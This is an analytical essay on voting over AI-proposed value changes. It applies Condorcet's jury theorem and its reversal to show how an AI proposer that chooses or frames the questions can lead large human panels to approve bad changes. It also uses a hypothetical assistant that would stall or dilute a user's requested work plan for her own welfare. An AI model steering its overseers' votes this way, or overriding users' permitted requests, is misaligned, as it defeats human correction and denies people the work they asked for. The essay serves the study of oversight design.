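# When a more capable AI chooses the questions: human majorities that are wrong more often than chance

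## Why a larger majority can be more often wrong

An AI system's values are the aims it pursues and how it weighs competing considerations. Developers have begun to write these values down. In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its AI model Claude, a step that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes as unprecedented. OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. Such documents change over time, and one way to approve the changes is to have people vote on them. Voting is especially difficult when the AI system itself suggests the change, because a capable system may understand the consequences far better than the voters do, and because it can decide which changes they get to vote on. An AI system in that position is a *proposer*, and a *value change* is a specific change to its aims or to how it weighs competing considerations.

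By Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, a majority vote of a hundred people is more likely to be right than a vote of ten, as most people would expect, provided that the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter is instead more likely to be wrong, the same mathematics makes the majority of a hundred more likely to be wrong than the majority of ten.

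In a hypothetical case, a user asks her AI assistant to plan three weeks of night work that will plainly exhaust her. At present, the assistant draws up the plan and adds a warning. It proposes changing its values to give a user's long-term welfare more weight against her stated wishes. In a case like this one, it might then stall or give her a gentler plan than she asked for. A panel of eleven people reads the proposal and votes yes or no. The arithmetic below assumes that one answer is correct, but it doesn't depend on what makes an answer about values correct. Suppose the change is bad, so a majority for yes is a *false approval*. If the change were good, a majority for no would be a *false rejection*.

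The panel, the proposal and the vote are all hypothetical. A brief web search in late 2026 found no developer that had put changes proposed by its own AI to a human vote, though it could easily have missed an internal or little-noticed trial. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the public does not yet have a democratic process for contesting an AI constitution, and the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about the missing consent of the governed. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic's constitution does not settle who has to approve amendments to it. Anthropic has trained a model on principles supplied by members of the public, but in that exercise people wrote the proposals rather than ruling on ones written by an AI.

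### Condorcet's theorem and its mirror image

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, asked how likely the majority of an assembly or tribunal is to decide correctly. His answer, the Condorcet jury theorem, applies when a question has exactly two answers and people vote for the one they believe. It assumes that votes are independent, so learning whether one person voted correctly gives no information about whether another did. It also assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and that *p* is above one half. The literature on the theorem calls *p* competence, but *accuracy* is a plainer word. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

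For an odd number *n* of voters, Goodin and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic aspects of representative government*, give the probability of a correct majority as

$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *h* voters are right. The binomial coefficient counts the ways of picking which *h* voters those are, and the powers of *p* and 1 − *p* give the probability of each way. The sum runs over every value of *h* that makes a majority. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Larger groups need a computer but no new idea. In percentages:

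| Voters | *p* = 0.60 | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.50 | *p* = 0.45 | *p* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | 65 | 57 | 50 | 43 | 35 |
| 11 | 75 | 63 | 50 | 37 | 25 |
| 101 | 98 | 84 | 50 | 16 | 2 |
| 1,001 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 50 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The law of large numbers explains the left side of the table. The share of correct votes varies around *p* from panel to panel, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For *p* = 0.6, this is about 15 percentage points with 11 voters, 5 with 101 and 1.5 with 1,001. The majority is wrong only when the share of correct votes falls from its expected 60% to below 50%. A ten-point drop is common with 11 voters, where it is less than one standard deviation, but it is about two standard deviations with 101 voters and more than six with 1,001.

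The same reasoning applies when *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.4, the share of correct votes settles around 40% as the panel grows, so a correct majority depends on an upward chance fluctuation that becomes increasingly rare. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) covers all three cases. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1 if *p* is above one half, falls towards 0 if *p* is below one half, and stays at one half if *p* is exactly one half. The case where it falls towards 0 is called the *reversed jury theorem*.

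If each panellist has a 0.4 chance of judging the welfare proposal correctly, a panel of eleven correctly rejects the change about 25% of the time. Enlarging the panel to 101 cuts that to about 2%. The organiser cannot detect the problem from the tally alone, because a panel of 101 will typically cast about 60 votes for a bad change if its members' accuracy is 0.4, and about the same number for a good change if their accuracy is 0.6.

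Real panellists differ in accuracy, but these differences matter little in very large groups. Owen and colleagues proved that the majority in such a group is nearly always right if the average accuracy is above one half, and nearly always wrong if it is below. Small groups can be exceptions. Three voters with accuracies of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 have an average of 0.48, yet their majority is right about 52% of the time, because the two good voters can outvote the one who is always wrong. A small group can also have an average slightly above one half and a majority that is usually wrong. An average close to one half therefore doesn't determine whether the majority of a panel of eleven is usually right, but an average clearly below one half means that the majority of a panel of a thousand is nearly always wrong.

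### What Condorcet wrote about large assemblies

Condorcet knew about the reversal and expected it to happen in practice. The relevant passages appear in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), an exchange about Condorcet and Rousseau in which the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron says the theorem "faces two ways". Condorcet wrote that "a very numerous assembly cannot be composed of very enlightened men" and that its members would probably combine ignorance with prejudice on many matters. There would therefore be many questions on which each member was more likely to be wrong than right, and on those questions a larger assembly was more likely to decide wrongly.

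Size has two separate effects in this argument. In the reversed theorem, individual accuracy *p* stays fixed at, say, 0.4 while the group grows, and the majority becomes more likely to be wrong. In recruitment, *p* itself falls, because a larger assembly takes in less educated people. Waldron notes that adding people helps a majority whose members are above chance but may also lower their average accuracy, and nothing guarantees that these effects cancel out. The recruitment effect depends on how the organiser finds the members. A panel of 101 drawn by lot has the same expected individual accuracy as a panel of eleven drawn by lot from the same population, so Condorcet's worry about who gets in does not apply to it, but the reversed theorem still applies in full.

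Condorcet proposed limiting large assemblies to matters of security, liberty and property, on which people's direct personal interest could inform them well enough. On other matters, a large assembly might choose the members of a smaller one, since people who cannot answer a hard question may still recognise someone who can. Waldron doubts that this is safe, because voters may pick representatives who share their prejudices. Condorcet's limit is also hard to apply to the welfare proposal, because personal interest informs people about only part of it. Everyone has wanted something that was bad for them, but few people have any experience of what happens when one assistant applies the same new weighting to millions of users.

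### Accuracy belongs to a voter and a question together

The *p* in the formula is the probability that a person answers a given question correctly, so it can vary from question to question for the same person. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a trial in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a security camera recording. Jurors who decide most cases correctly will nearly always get this one wrong, and the few who get it right may do so only because they were not paying attention to the recording.

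The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the circumstances of a decision truth-conducive for a voter if they bring her accuracy above one half, neutral if they leave it at one half, and misleading if they bring it below. By extension, a *misleading question* is one on which voters' accuracy is below one half. A voter's general accuracy is an average over many questions, so it can be high even if some of those questions are misleading.

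The eleven panellists could easily be more accurate than chance on one question and less accurate than chance on another. Suppose someone asks them whether the assistant should read a user's private messages, without telling her, to judge her welfare. Most would say no, and if that is right, their accuracy might be 0.8. When asked about the welfare proposal, they may picture an addict who asks for help getting a drug, or a friend they wish somebody had stopped. In these cases, overriding the person's wish looks kind and obviously right. But if most of the harm from the change would fall on ordinary users with ordinary plans, whom hardly anyone pictures, the same panellists might have an accuracy of 0.4, despite being just as sincere and attentive. Their success on the first question would be no evidence of their accuracy on the second.

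The wording of a question can also affect how often a panel is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of climate experts asked whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Any exact figure is improbable in advance, so sensible experts will tend to answer no, and if the figure happens to be right, most of them will be wrong. A panel asked whether one precise weighting of welfare is the best one has the same problem. If the question is whether the new weighting improves on the present one, the two answers are closer to equally likely in advance.

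### Why ignorance alone does not bring accuracy below one half

A voter who knows nothing about a question with two answers can toss a coin, and the coin is right half the time. Ignorance by itself therefore gives a *p* near one half. A few informed people are enough to lift it. Suppose that a fraction *k* of the population knows the correct answer and everyone else guesses. The accuracy of a randomly drawn voter is then

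$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{k}{2}$$

If one person in ten knows the answer and the rest guess, *p* is 0.55, and the majority of a 101-person panel will be right about 84% of the time, even though about 90 members are guessing. The main strength of majority voting is that the guesses roughly cancel, so the informed votes usually decide the result.

Now let a further fraction *m* hold the same mistaken conviction. These people do not guess; they all vote for the wrong answer. Accuracy becomes

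$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k-m) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{k-m}{2}$$

and it drops below one half exactly when the misled outnumber the informed. If a tenth of the population sees why the welfare proposal is bad, three tenths are sure it is good because they have the addict in mind, and the rest have no idea, *p* is 0.4. Most people in this population hold no false belief at all. A minority with a *shared error*, a mistake that many make together because they have the same bias or saw the same argument, is enough to reverse the theorem.

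A general leaning towards yes has the same effect. If panellists learn nothing from the proposal, but each has a 70% chance of voting yes because the proposer seems clever and well-meaning, their accuracy is 0.7 when the change is good and 0.3 when it is bad. They know no more about the change than coin-tossers would, but because they lean the same way, a panel of eleven will approve even a bad change about 92% of the time, as often as it approves a good one.

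Condorcet himself gave a narrower form of this explanation. He argued that when a voter does worse than he would at random, the reason can only lie in the voter's prejudices. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, explains that Condorcet used the word only for false beliefs that authority had instilled and that people held on to out of timidity or sloth. He traced these beliefs to deception by the powerful few. His account fits the worry about a proposer with an interest in the result rather well, but it is too narrow. The jurors with the camera recording reason sensibly from evidence that happens to point the wrong way, and they are neither slothful nor deceived by anyone. An honest proposer whose evidence was misleading could likewise lead a careful panel below chance without any prejudice on either side.

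### Independence when everyone reads the same proposal

The reversed theorem assumes that votes are independent, but this appears to conflict with the reason accuracy falls below one half. Something pushes many voters toward the same wrong answer, and Goodin and Spiekermann treat that push as a violation of independence. They write that voters can be systematically worse than random only if they know the right answer and perversely vote against it, or if a common factor leads them astray.

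Whether the votes are independent depends on what is held fixed. Before anyone knows whether the proposer's explanation is sound, the votes are correlated. If one panellist turns out to be wrong, the explanation is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Secret ballots and separate rooms do not remove this correlation, because it comes from the shared material and not from contact between voters. Once the question and the explanation are given, the votes are independent, because each panellist reacts to the text in her own way and one reaction gives no further information about another. The text then affects the votes only through *p*.

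This move runs into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed every influence the voters share, and in some of the resulting circumstances their accuracy will almost inevitably be below one half. A vote on a value change concerns one particular question with one particular explanation attached, so the relevant *p* is the panellists' accuracy on that question after they have read that explanation, not the accuracy of people's judgement in general.

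The same analysis applies when panellists discuss the question before voting. Waldron argues, in the exchange with Estlund and colleagues, that a voter remains independent if a colleague's arguments persuade her, but not if she votes a certain way just because the colleague does. One should therefore measure accuracy just before the vote, after discussion has ended. Discussion can raise or lower accuracy, since it can spread a prejudice as well as correct one.

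Extra voters can also stop helping when people copy an opinion leader. Suppose that each voter would be right with probability *p* = 0.6 when deciding alone, but follows the leader with some fixed probability. By Goodin and Spiekermann's condition, the majority of a large group is still almost certain to be right if the probability of following the leader is below (*p* − 0.5)/*p*, which here is one in six. Above one in six, the majority is only as reliable as the leader, however many people vote. A shared error is worse, because each extra voter then makes the wrong result more likely.

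One theoretical objection is that systematic error cannot last. Both Dietrich and Spiekermann and Goodin and Spiekermann observe that a voter who learns she is usually wrong can reverse all her answers and become usually right. This is a good reason to doubt that people are below chance on questions in general, but it offers little help with a single misleading question. A panellist who is right on 70% of all questions would be right on only 30% if she reversed every answer. To gain anything, she would have to reverse only her answers to the misleading questions. She would therefore need some sign, other than her own judgement of the proposal, that people like her go wrong on this question.

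## Decide what would make a vote on a value change wrong

Accuracy can only be measured on a question that has a correct answer, and the arithmetic above assumed that the welfare change was bad. Anyone running a real vote has to say what "bad" means, and it can't mean "whatever most people vote against", because then the majority would be right by definition.

Joshua Cohen gave the best-known statement of this requirement in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986). His definition, which *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) quotes in full, has three parts. First, there is a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on current consensus or the results of votes. Second, voters express beliefs about what that standard requires, not personal preferences. Third, they adjust those beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

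The ballot should state the standard panellists are to apply. If six panellists vote on whether the new weighting would be better for users in general, and five on whether they would like such an assistant themselves, the tally mixes answers to two questions and no single accuracy figure describes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the same ambiguity in presidential elections, where voters may be asking who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

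A standard for judging a vote can depend on people, as long as it doesn't depend on the vote itself. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the political philosopher David Estlund requires only that the standard be logically independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision. The standard could be what people would agree to in a hypothetical ideal discussion. It could also be one that a society constructed for itself, as long as it did so before the decision.

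### Moral truth

On one view, the new weighting is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, including the developer, the proposer and the whole public after long reflection. If obstructing work that competent adults have chosen wrongs them, a panel that unanimously approves the change is mistaken. Part of the question is empirical, such as how often the assistant would misjudge what is good for a user, and ordinary evidence can settle some of that even if people never agree about the ethics.

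This standard is attractive mainly because it allows that a whole society can be wrong, even if its members would still defend their practice after thinking hard about it. Some theorists reject political truth because they fear that if there are true answers, some people may know them better, and perhaps those people should rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected partly on these grounds. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, thinks they should instead reject the step from knowing better to being entitled to rule, because no expert has credentials that every reasonable citizen could accept. The same problem arises with an AI proposer, which may well be the best judge of the welfare change even though the panel has no agreed way to confirm that it is.

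The main difficulty is that nobody has a known correct answer to check the vote against. Estlund acknowledges in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people doubt political questions have correct answers at all. Even if they do, a losing minority can always defend its view. A dissenter must believe that the voters were more likely than chance to be right in order to trust a large majority, but she need only believe that they were less likely than chance to be right in order to keep her own opinion. Estlund sees no firmer basis for one belief than the other. If the panel approves the welfare change by seven votes to four, the four can say that the question was misleading, and the tally does not prove them wrong.

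Estlund doubts that even known reliability would settle the matter. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, where 999 of the statements are true. You draw the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. He thinks you could grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still not accept it. This is a strange claim about belief, since thinking a statement almost certainly true is very close to accepting it. It is more convincing as a claim about how people treat moral experts, and a developer should not expect dissenters to change their minds because a reliable panel outvoted them.

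### What the voters would accept on reflection

A less demanding standard ties the correct answer to the voters' own values, but not to the opinions they have on the day. On ideal-observer theories, which have roots in David Hume and Adam Smith, the right judgement is the one a fully informed and impartial person would make. John Rawls's version is reflective equilibrium, which he described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts from her considered judgements, those she makes when reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, taking account of rival principles and the arguments for and against them, until her principles and judgements agree.

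A panellist might first judge that an assistant should not help an addict get a drug, and that a grown woman may decide to exhaust herself for three weeks. The principle that long-term welfare outweighs a person's wishes fits the first judgement but not the second. The panellist can narrow the principle, perhaps to cases where addiction has impaired someone's choice, or give up the second judgement. She then tries other cases, such as a patient who refuses treatment or a runner who trains through an injury. If this process would lead her to oppose the welfare change, her yes vote today is an error by her own standards.

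This is a natural standard for a vote on values. It requires no moral facts beyond what people would accept, but it still allows that they may be wrong now. It also fits Cohen's own work. According to Schwartzberg, he already doubted in 1986 that democracy was fundamentally about pooling opinions on an independent standard, and he turned to public deliberation instead. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) says that, in his theory, a consensus among ideal democratic agents constitutes what is right.

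Such a consensus may not exist, because different people can reach different equilibria. Rawls allowed that even one person might not have a unique equilibrium. If the eleven panellists would reach different ones, the organiser needs a further rule, for instance that the correct answer is the one most of them would accept. The reflection is also hypothetical, so someone has to estimate its result, and a proposer that argues well may change that result.

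### Commitments already adopted

Suppose the developer has published a rule that the assistant will help adults with lawful plans and state any concerns openly. A change that leads it to stall on the night-work plan breaks that rule. If correctness means keeping existing commitments, a vote for the change is a false approval, and an outsider can show this by reading the rule. Users may also have relied on the rule. The proposer can dispute how to interpret the rule but cannot alter the text that existed before the vote.

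Catherine Elgin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in its account of Rawls's method, points out that a set of beliefs can be coherent merely because its holder has ignored whatever doesn't fit. She therefore argues that people should keep their initial commitments unless they have a reason to abandon them. A clever case for the welfare change might be coherent and still leave out the users it would harm.

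Every value change alters existing commitments, so a standard of strict fidelity to them would make every change wrong, including one that corrected a mistake. One could appeal to deeper commitments instead, but these tend to be vague. If a document contains commitments to both users' welfare and respect for their choices, the panel still can't tell from it whether a change that favors one over the other is wrong.

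The same problem arises with individual users. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request should have authority. Always following the earlier one risks what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot that optimises for what a user wanted at the start, when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, may go on encouraging those patterns even though he would have come to question them. A founding document can preserve its authors' blind spots in a similar way.

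### Approval as its own standard

On the purely procedural view, a change is right because the panel approved it in the proper way. Rawls contrasted pure procedures with imperfect ones such as a criminal trial, where the defendant is either guilty or not, but no procedure is sure to reach the correct verdict. In a fair lottery, the right winner is simply whoever draws the winning ticket. If a vote on the welfare change is like the lottery, the majority cannot be wrong, and the reversed jury theorem does not apply.

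Fabienne Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, makes the best case for this kind of view, though her claim is about when a decision is legitimate, meaning that it binds people. She argues that reasonable people have irreducibly different values, and that respecting them as agents means letting them take part in judging the alternatives, not just giving them a good outcome. She adds that people learn from one another in deliberation and discover what their problems and options are. A theory that measures decisions against an independent truth tends to treat lasting dissent as somebody's error, even though the dissenters may have noticed something others missed.

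Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as a vote, even after a full discussion. Peter replies that deliberation also shapes people's preferences and the political agenda, which a coin toss does not. Her reply works well for a parliament but less well for a panel that can only say yes or no to an AI's finished proposal. In that case the AI has set the agenda, and the panellists may have formed their preferences largely from material it wrote. A proceduralist could still call that vote unfair, but not mistaken. She could also say little to a conscientious panellist who asks which way to vote, since on her view neither answer is better before the votes are counted.

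Estlund holds that a wrong decision can still be legitimate and binding, provided the procedure was fair and all reasonable citizens could accept that it does better than chance and better than the fair alternatives. A developer could then act on an approval while admitting that it might be a mistake. But a procedure in which the proposer picks the questions may do worse than chance, and it would then fail Estlund's condition.

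### When the argument moves the yardstick

The reflection standard has a particular weakness when the proposer argues its own case, because the argument can change what people would accept on reflection. Suppose most people would reject the welfare change on reflection before they read anything from the proposer. The proposer then gives them a long, well-written case full of people who wished somebody had stopped them. After reading it, most would accept the change on reflection, and seven voters in ten say yes. Their accuracy is 0.3 if the right answer is what most would have accepted before reading the case, and the majority of a large panel is then almost certainly wrong. If the right answer is what most would accept now, their accuracy is 0.7 and the same majority is almost certainly right.

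Some of this movement may be ordinary learning. The case might contain facts about night work that the voters had never heard, and informed reflection ought to include them. In Rawls's ideal, selective argument would do no harm, because the person considers every relevant argument, including those the proposer left out. But Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this ideal, and accepted that the course of reflection might affect its conclusion. So whoever chooses the arguments can influence the result of any reflection people could actually carry out. Even experts may be open to this influence. In a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor familiarity with the topic reduced the effect.

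Carroll and colleagues formalise the problem by representing a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given time as a parameter θ, which the AI's actions can change. Each θ has its own reward function for scoring what the AI does. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each step will therefore expose him every time if there are more than two steps, although he would have objected at the outset.

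They also observe that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. The mathematics alone may therefore not distinguish manipulation from education, so someone has to judge the influence itself. For the welfare proposal, that means looking at what the proposer told the panel and what it left out.

One reply is to fix the standard before anyone hears the case, by asking people to record their judgements on concrete examples, such as whether an assistant may delay a harmless request without telling the user or overrule an adult about her sleep. The proposer cannot influence those answers afterwards, but they may rest on ignorance, and holding people to them risks the same lock-in as holding Alice to her diet. In a milder version, the organiser decides in advance what information people will receive, who will supply the arguments and how long people will have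 to reflect, and then accepts whatever they conclude. The recorded judgements can keep a presumption in their favour, as Elgin suggests, so that the proposer has to explain any departure from them.

Another reply is to require the same verdict when the arguments are presented in different orders. Some groups would read the case for the change first and others the case against. Some would start with the example of the addict and others with a nurse who has agreed to cover night shifts. If the majority changes with the order, reflection has not produced a stable answer, and the organiser has good reason not to treat the change as approved. This test needs more people and detects only sensitivity to order. If every version contains the same false claim and nobody rebuts it, all the groups may agree on the wrong answer.

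We still have to choose between protecting people from influence and letting them learn. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many settings. For a vote on an AI's own values, it seems better to err towards caution and settle the standard early. This is because the proposer can resubmit a good change that the panel rejects, but a bad change may affect millions of users before anyone reverses it.

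### False approvals and false rejections

That argument treats the two kinds of mistake differently, which a single accuracy figure cannot do. Let *a* be a voter's accuracy on good changes, *b* her accuracy on bad ones, and *g* the share of proposals that are good. Her overall accuracy is

$$p = g\,a + (1-g)\,b$$

Voters who approve everything have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so their overall accuracy is *g*. If 80 of 100 proposals are good, they score 80% without reading any of them. Voters who read the proposals and are right about 70% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones score only 72%. The table shows what majorities of eleven would do with the 100 proposals on average, if the careful voters judge each proposal independently.

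| | Voters who approve everything | Careful voters |
|---|---|---|
| Good change approved | 80 | 74 |
| Good change rejected (false rejection) | 0 | 6 |
| Bad change approved (false approval) | 20 | under 1 |
| Bad change rejected | 0 | nearly 20 |
| Accuracy of one voter | 80% | 72% |

The careful panel makes far fewer mistakes even though its members are individually less accurate. Their errors are scattered, so the majority usually outvotes the members who are wrong, while the voters who approve everything are all wrong together on every bad change. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of the jury theorem for a court requires each judge to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. An organiser likewise needs separate values for *a* and *b*, and both should be above one half.

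A further decision is how much each kind of mistake matters. Rejecting everything here would produce 80 false rejections, and approving everything would produce 20 false approvals. If a false approval does more than four times the harm of a false rejection, a panel that always says no is better than one that always says yes, even though it is right only 20% of the time. False rejections can also be serious, for instance when the change would have repaired a dangerous fault.

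Overall accuracy also depends on *g*, which the voters do not control. If only 20 of the 100 proposals were good, voters who approve everything would go from 80% accuracy to 20% without changing how they vote.

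## Work out how the choice of questions changes voters' accuracy

The proposer, rather than the voters, decides how many good and bad changes go on the ballot, and which ones. Which ones it picks matters because people recognise some bad changes far more easily than others. A proposer can therefore change the results of a series of votes without changing how any panellist would judge any question.

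### What a large majority gets right

Write $p(x)$ for accuracy on question *x*, and suppose the questions come from a mix in which *x* has the share $\mu(x)$. Given the question and everything the voters read about it, their votes are independent, so the majority of *n* voters is right on *x* with the probability $P_n$ that Condorcet's formula gives for an accuracy of $p(x)$. Over the whole mix, the majority is right with probability

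$$\sum_x \mu(x)\, P_n\big(p(x)\big)$$

As *n* grows, $P_n$ tends to 1, stays at one half or tends to 0, depending on whether $p(x)$ is above, at or below one half. The sum therefore tends to

$$\Pr\big(p(x) > \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12 \Pr\big(p(x) = \tfrac12\big)$$

The majority vote of a very large group is right on the questions where voters' accuracy is above one half and wrong on the rest, leaving aside questions where accuracy is exactly one half.

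Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, proved this limit as part of a new jury theorem. In their example, a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming. The economists never talk to one another, but they read the same figures and rely on the same theories. If 80% of such questions are easy and 20% are hard, adding economists raises the majority's accuracy toward 80% but no higher.

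As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the voters' average accuracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine voters who are right with probability 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.49 on the other half. Their average accuracy is 0.74, but the majority of a very large group is right on only half of the questions. The majority's accuracy falls to that level slowly because 0.49 is so close to 0.5. It is about 71% with 101 voters, 63% with 1,001 and 51% with 10,001. The average can also understate the majority's accuracy. If voters' accuracy is 0.55 on 70% of questions and 0.1 on the rest, their average is below 0.42, but the majority of a very large group is right on 70%.

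Suppose voters have an accuracy of 0.7 on 80% of *ordinary questions*, the ones they would face if no interested party had chosen them, and 0.3 on the other 20%. A proposer then chooses the *submitted questions*, drawing three quarters of them from the misleading 20%. The table shows the percentage of questions that the majority gets right.

| Voters | Ordinary questions (20% misleading) | Submitted questions (75% misleading) |
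|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 40 |
| 11 | 75 | 29 |
| 101 | 80 | 25 |
| Limit | 80 | 25 |

The voters are equally good at any given question in both columns. Only the mix differs, and it also determines whether adding voters helps. Let *q* be the share of questions with accuracy 0.7, and let *P* be the probability that the majority is right on one of them. By symmetry, the majority is right on a question with accuracy 0.3 with probability 1 − *P*, so overall it is right with probability

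$$qP + (1-q)(1-P) = (1-q) + (2q-1)P$$

Since *P* rises with the number of voters, the total rises if *q* is above one half and falls if *q* is below it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's more general theorem says that larger groups do better if accuracy is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Ordinary questions can satisfy this condition comfortably while the submitted ones violate it.

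Better-informed voters help a large group only on questions where their accuracy rises from below one half to above it. Raising accuracy on the misleading questions from 0.3 to 0.45 does almost nothing for a panel of several thousand, which will still get them wrong. For a panel of eleven, the same improvement raises the chance of a correct majority from 8% to 37%.

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, already observed that one can make a person arbitrarily incompetent by collecting only the problems she gets wrong. He set such collections aside as artificial, because a realistic court does not face only trials with misleading evidence. That seems right for courts, where one interested party doesn't usually pick the whole caseload, but in a vote on value changes an interested party might pick all the questions.

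### How strong the selection has to be

Let *e* be the share of misleading questions among ordinary ones, and suppose that the proposer can make any question at most *K* times as frequent on the ballot as it ordinarily is. If $w(x)$ is the factor by which it changes the frequency of question *x*, the share of misleading questions on the ballot is

$$\sum_{x\ \text{misleading}} w(x)\,\mu(x) \;\le\; K \sum_{x\ \text{misleading}} \mu(x) = Ke$$

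In the example above, the share of misleading questions rose from 20% to 75%, which takes a *K* of only 3.75. If 2% of ordinary questions are misleading, a *K* of 25 is enough to fill half the ballot with them, and a *K* of 50 to fill all of it. If only one question in a thousand is misleading, those figures rise to 500 and 1,000.

A *K* of 50 isn't hard to reach. Suppose the proposer drafts 1,000 possible changes to its values, 20 of them are misleading, and the ballot has room for 20. If the ballot is filled at random, each draft has a 2% chance of appearing, so voters would usually see one misleading question or none. A proposer that can tell which 20 are misleading submits exactly those, which makes each one 50 times as likely to appear. A human committee would need years to write a thousand serious proposals, but an AI system can do it with little effort.

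*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses best-of-*N* sampling, a common way of improving a language model's answers that has the same structure. The model drafts *N* answers, and a learned scoring model picks the one it rates highest. An answer can win only if it is among the *N* drafts, so no answer becomes more than *N* times as frequent, and *K* is at most *N*. The actual effect is somewhat weaker than this bound. If 2% of drafts are misleading, then even if the scoring model always ranks misleading changes first, the chance that it picks one from 50 drafts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. That chance reaches 50% with 35 drafts and 99% with 228.

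A cap on the number of drafts therefore limits the selection, but only if the proposer keeps to it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that whether best-of-*n* finds a rare exploit depends in practice on the exploit's initial probability and the number of draws. To enforce the cap, an organiser would have to know how many candidates the proposer considered, including any it discarded privately.

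Another way to limit *K* is to make the proposer choose less precisely. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, software agents that pick at random from some top fraction of their options instead of taking the best. An agent that picks from the top tenth makes no option more than ten times as frequent as it would be in an ordinary random draw. If 2% of ordinary questions are misleading, they can make up at most 20% of its ballot, even if every one of them ranks in the top tenth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even if you trust no particular apple. It also raises the problem of how to estimate the expected error or settle on an acceptable risk, and an organiser has the same problem with *e*.

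A more serious gap is that the bound covers only proposers that choose among questions that would ordinarily come up. A question that would never have come up has an ordinary frequency of zero, so no finite *K* can describe how much more often the proposer asks it. Best-of-*N* cannot produce such a question, because everything it returns came from the original model. But a proposer that knows how people misjudge addiction, for example, could write a new value change around that mistake, and a low *e* would then offer no protection.

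### Natural questions and induced questions

The share *e* depends on what counts as an ordinary question. Geoffrey Irving raised the same issue about debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in a May 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the theory he works with, a debate breaks a large question into many smaller ones, and people answer only a few of them. Irving points out that it isn't enough to assume people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones. We also have to say which distribution of questions ε refers to.

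Irving's post contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that trained debaters put to them. Debaters might steer people toward strange questions that they mostly get wrong, even if they are wrong on only 2% of natural questions. The post proposes a debate rule that tolerates a limited share of human errors, but the rule also needs a distribution over which to measure that share.

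In a vote, the ordinary questions are the natural distribution and the submitted questions are the induced one. The organiser can see the submitted questions on the ballot, but she may not know the natural distribution. Ordinary questions about an AI's values might be the changes that users ask for in complaints, that the developer's staff would have drafted, or that outside critics have suggested. Each would give a different *e*, and so a different bound for the same *K*.

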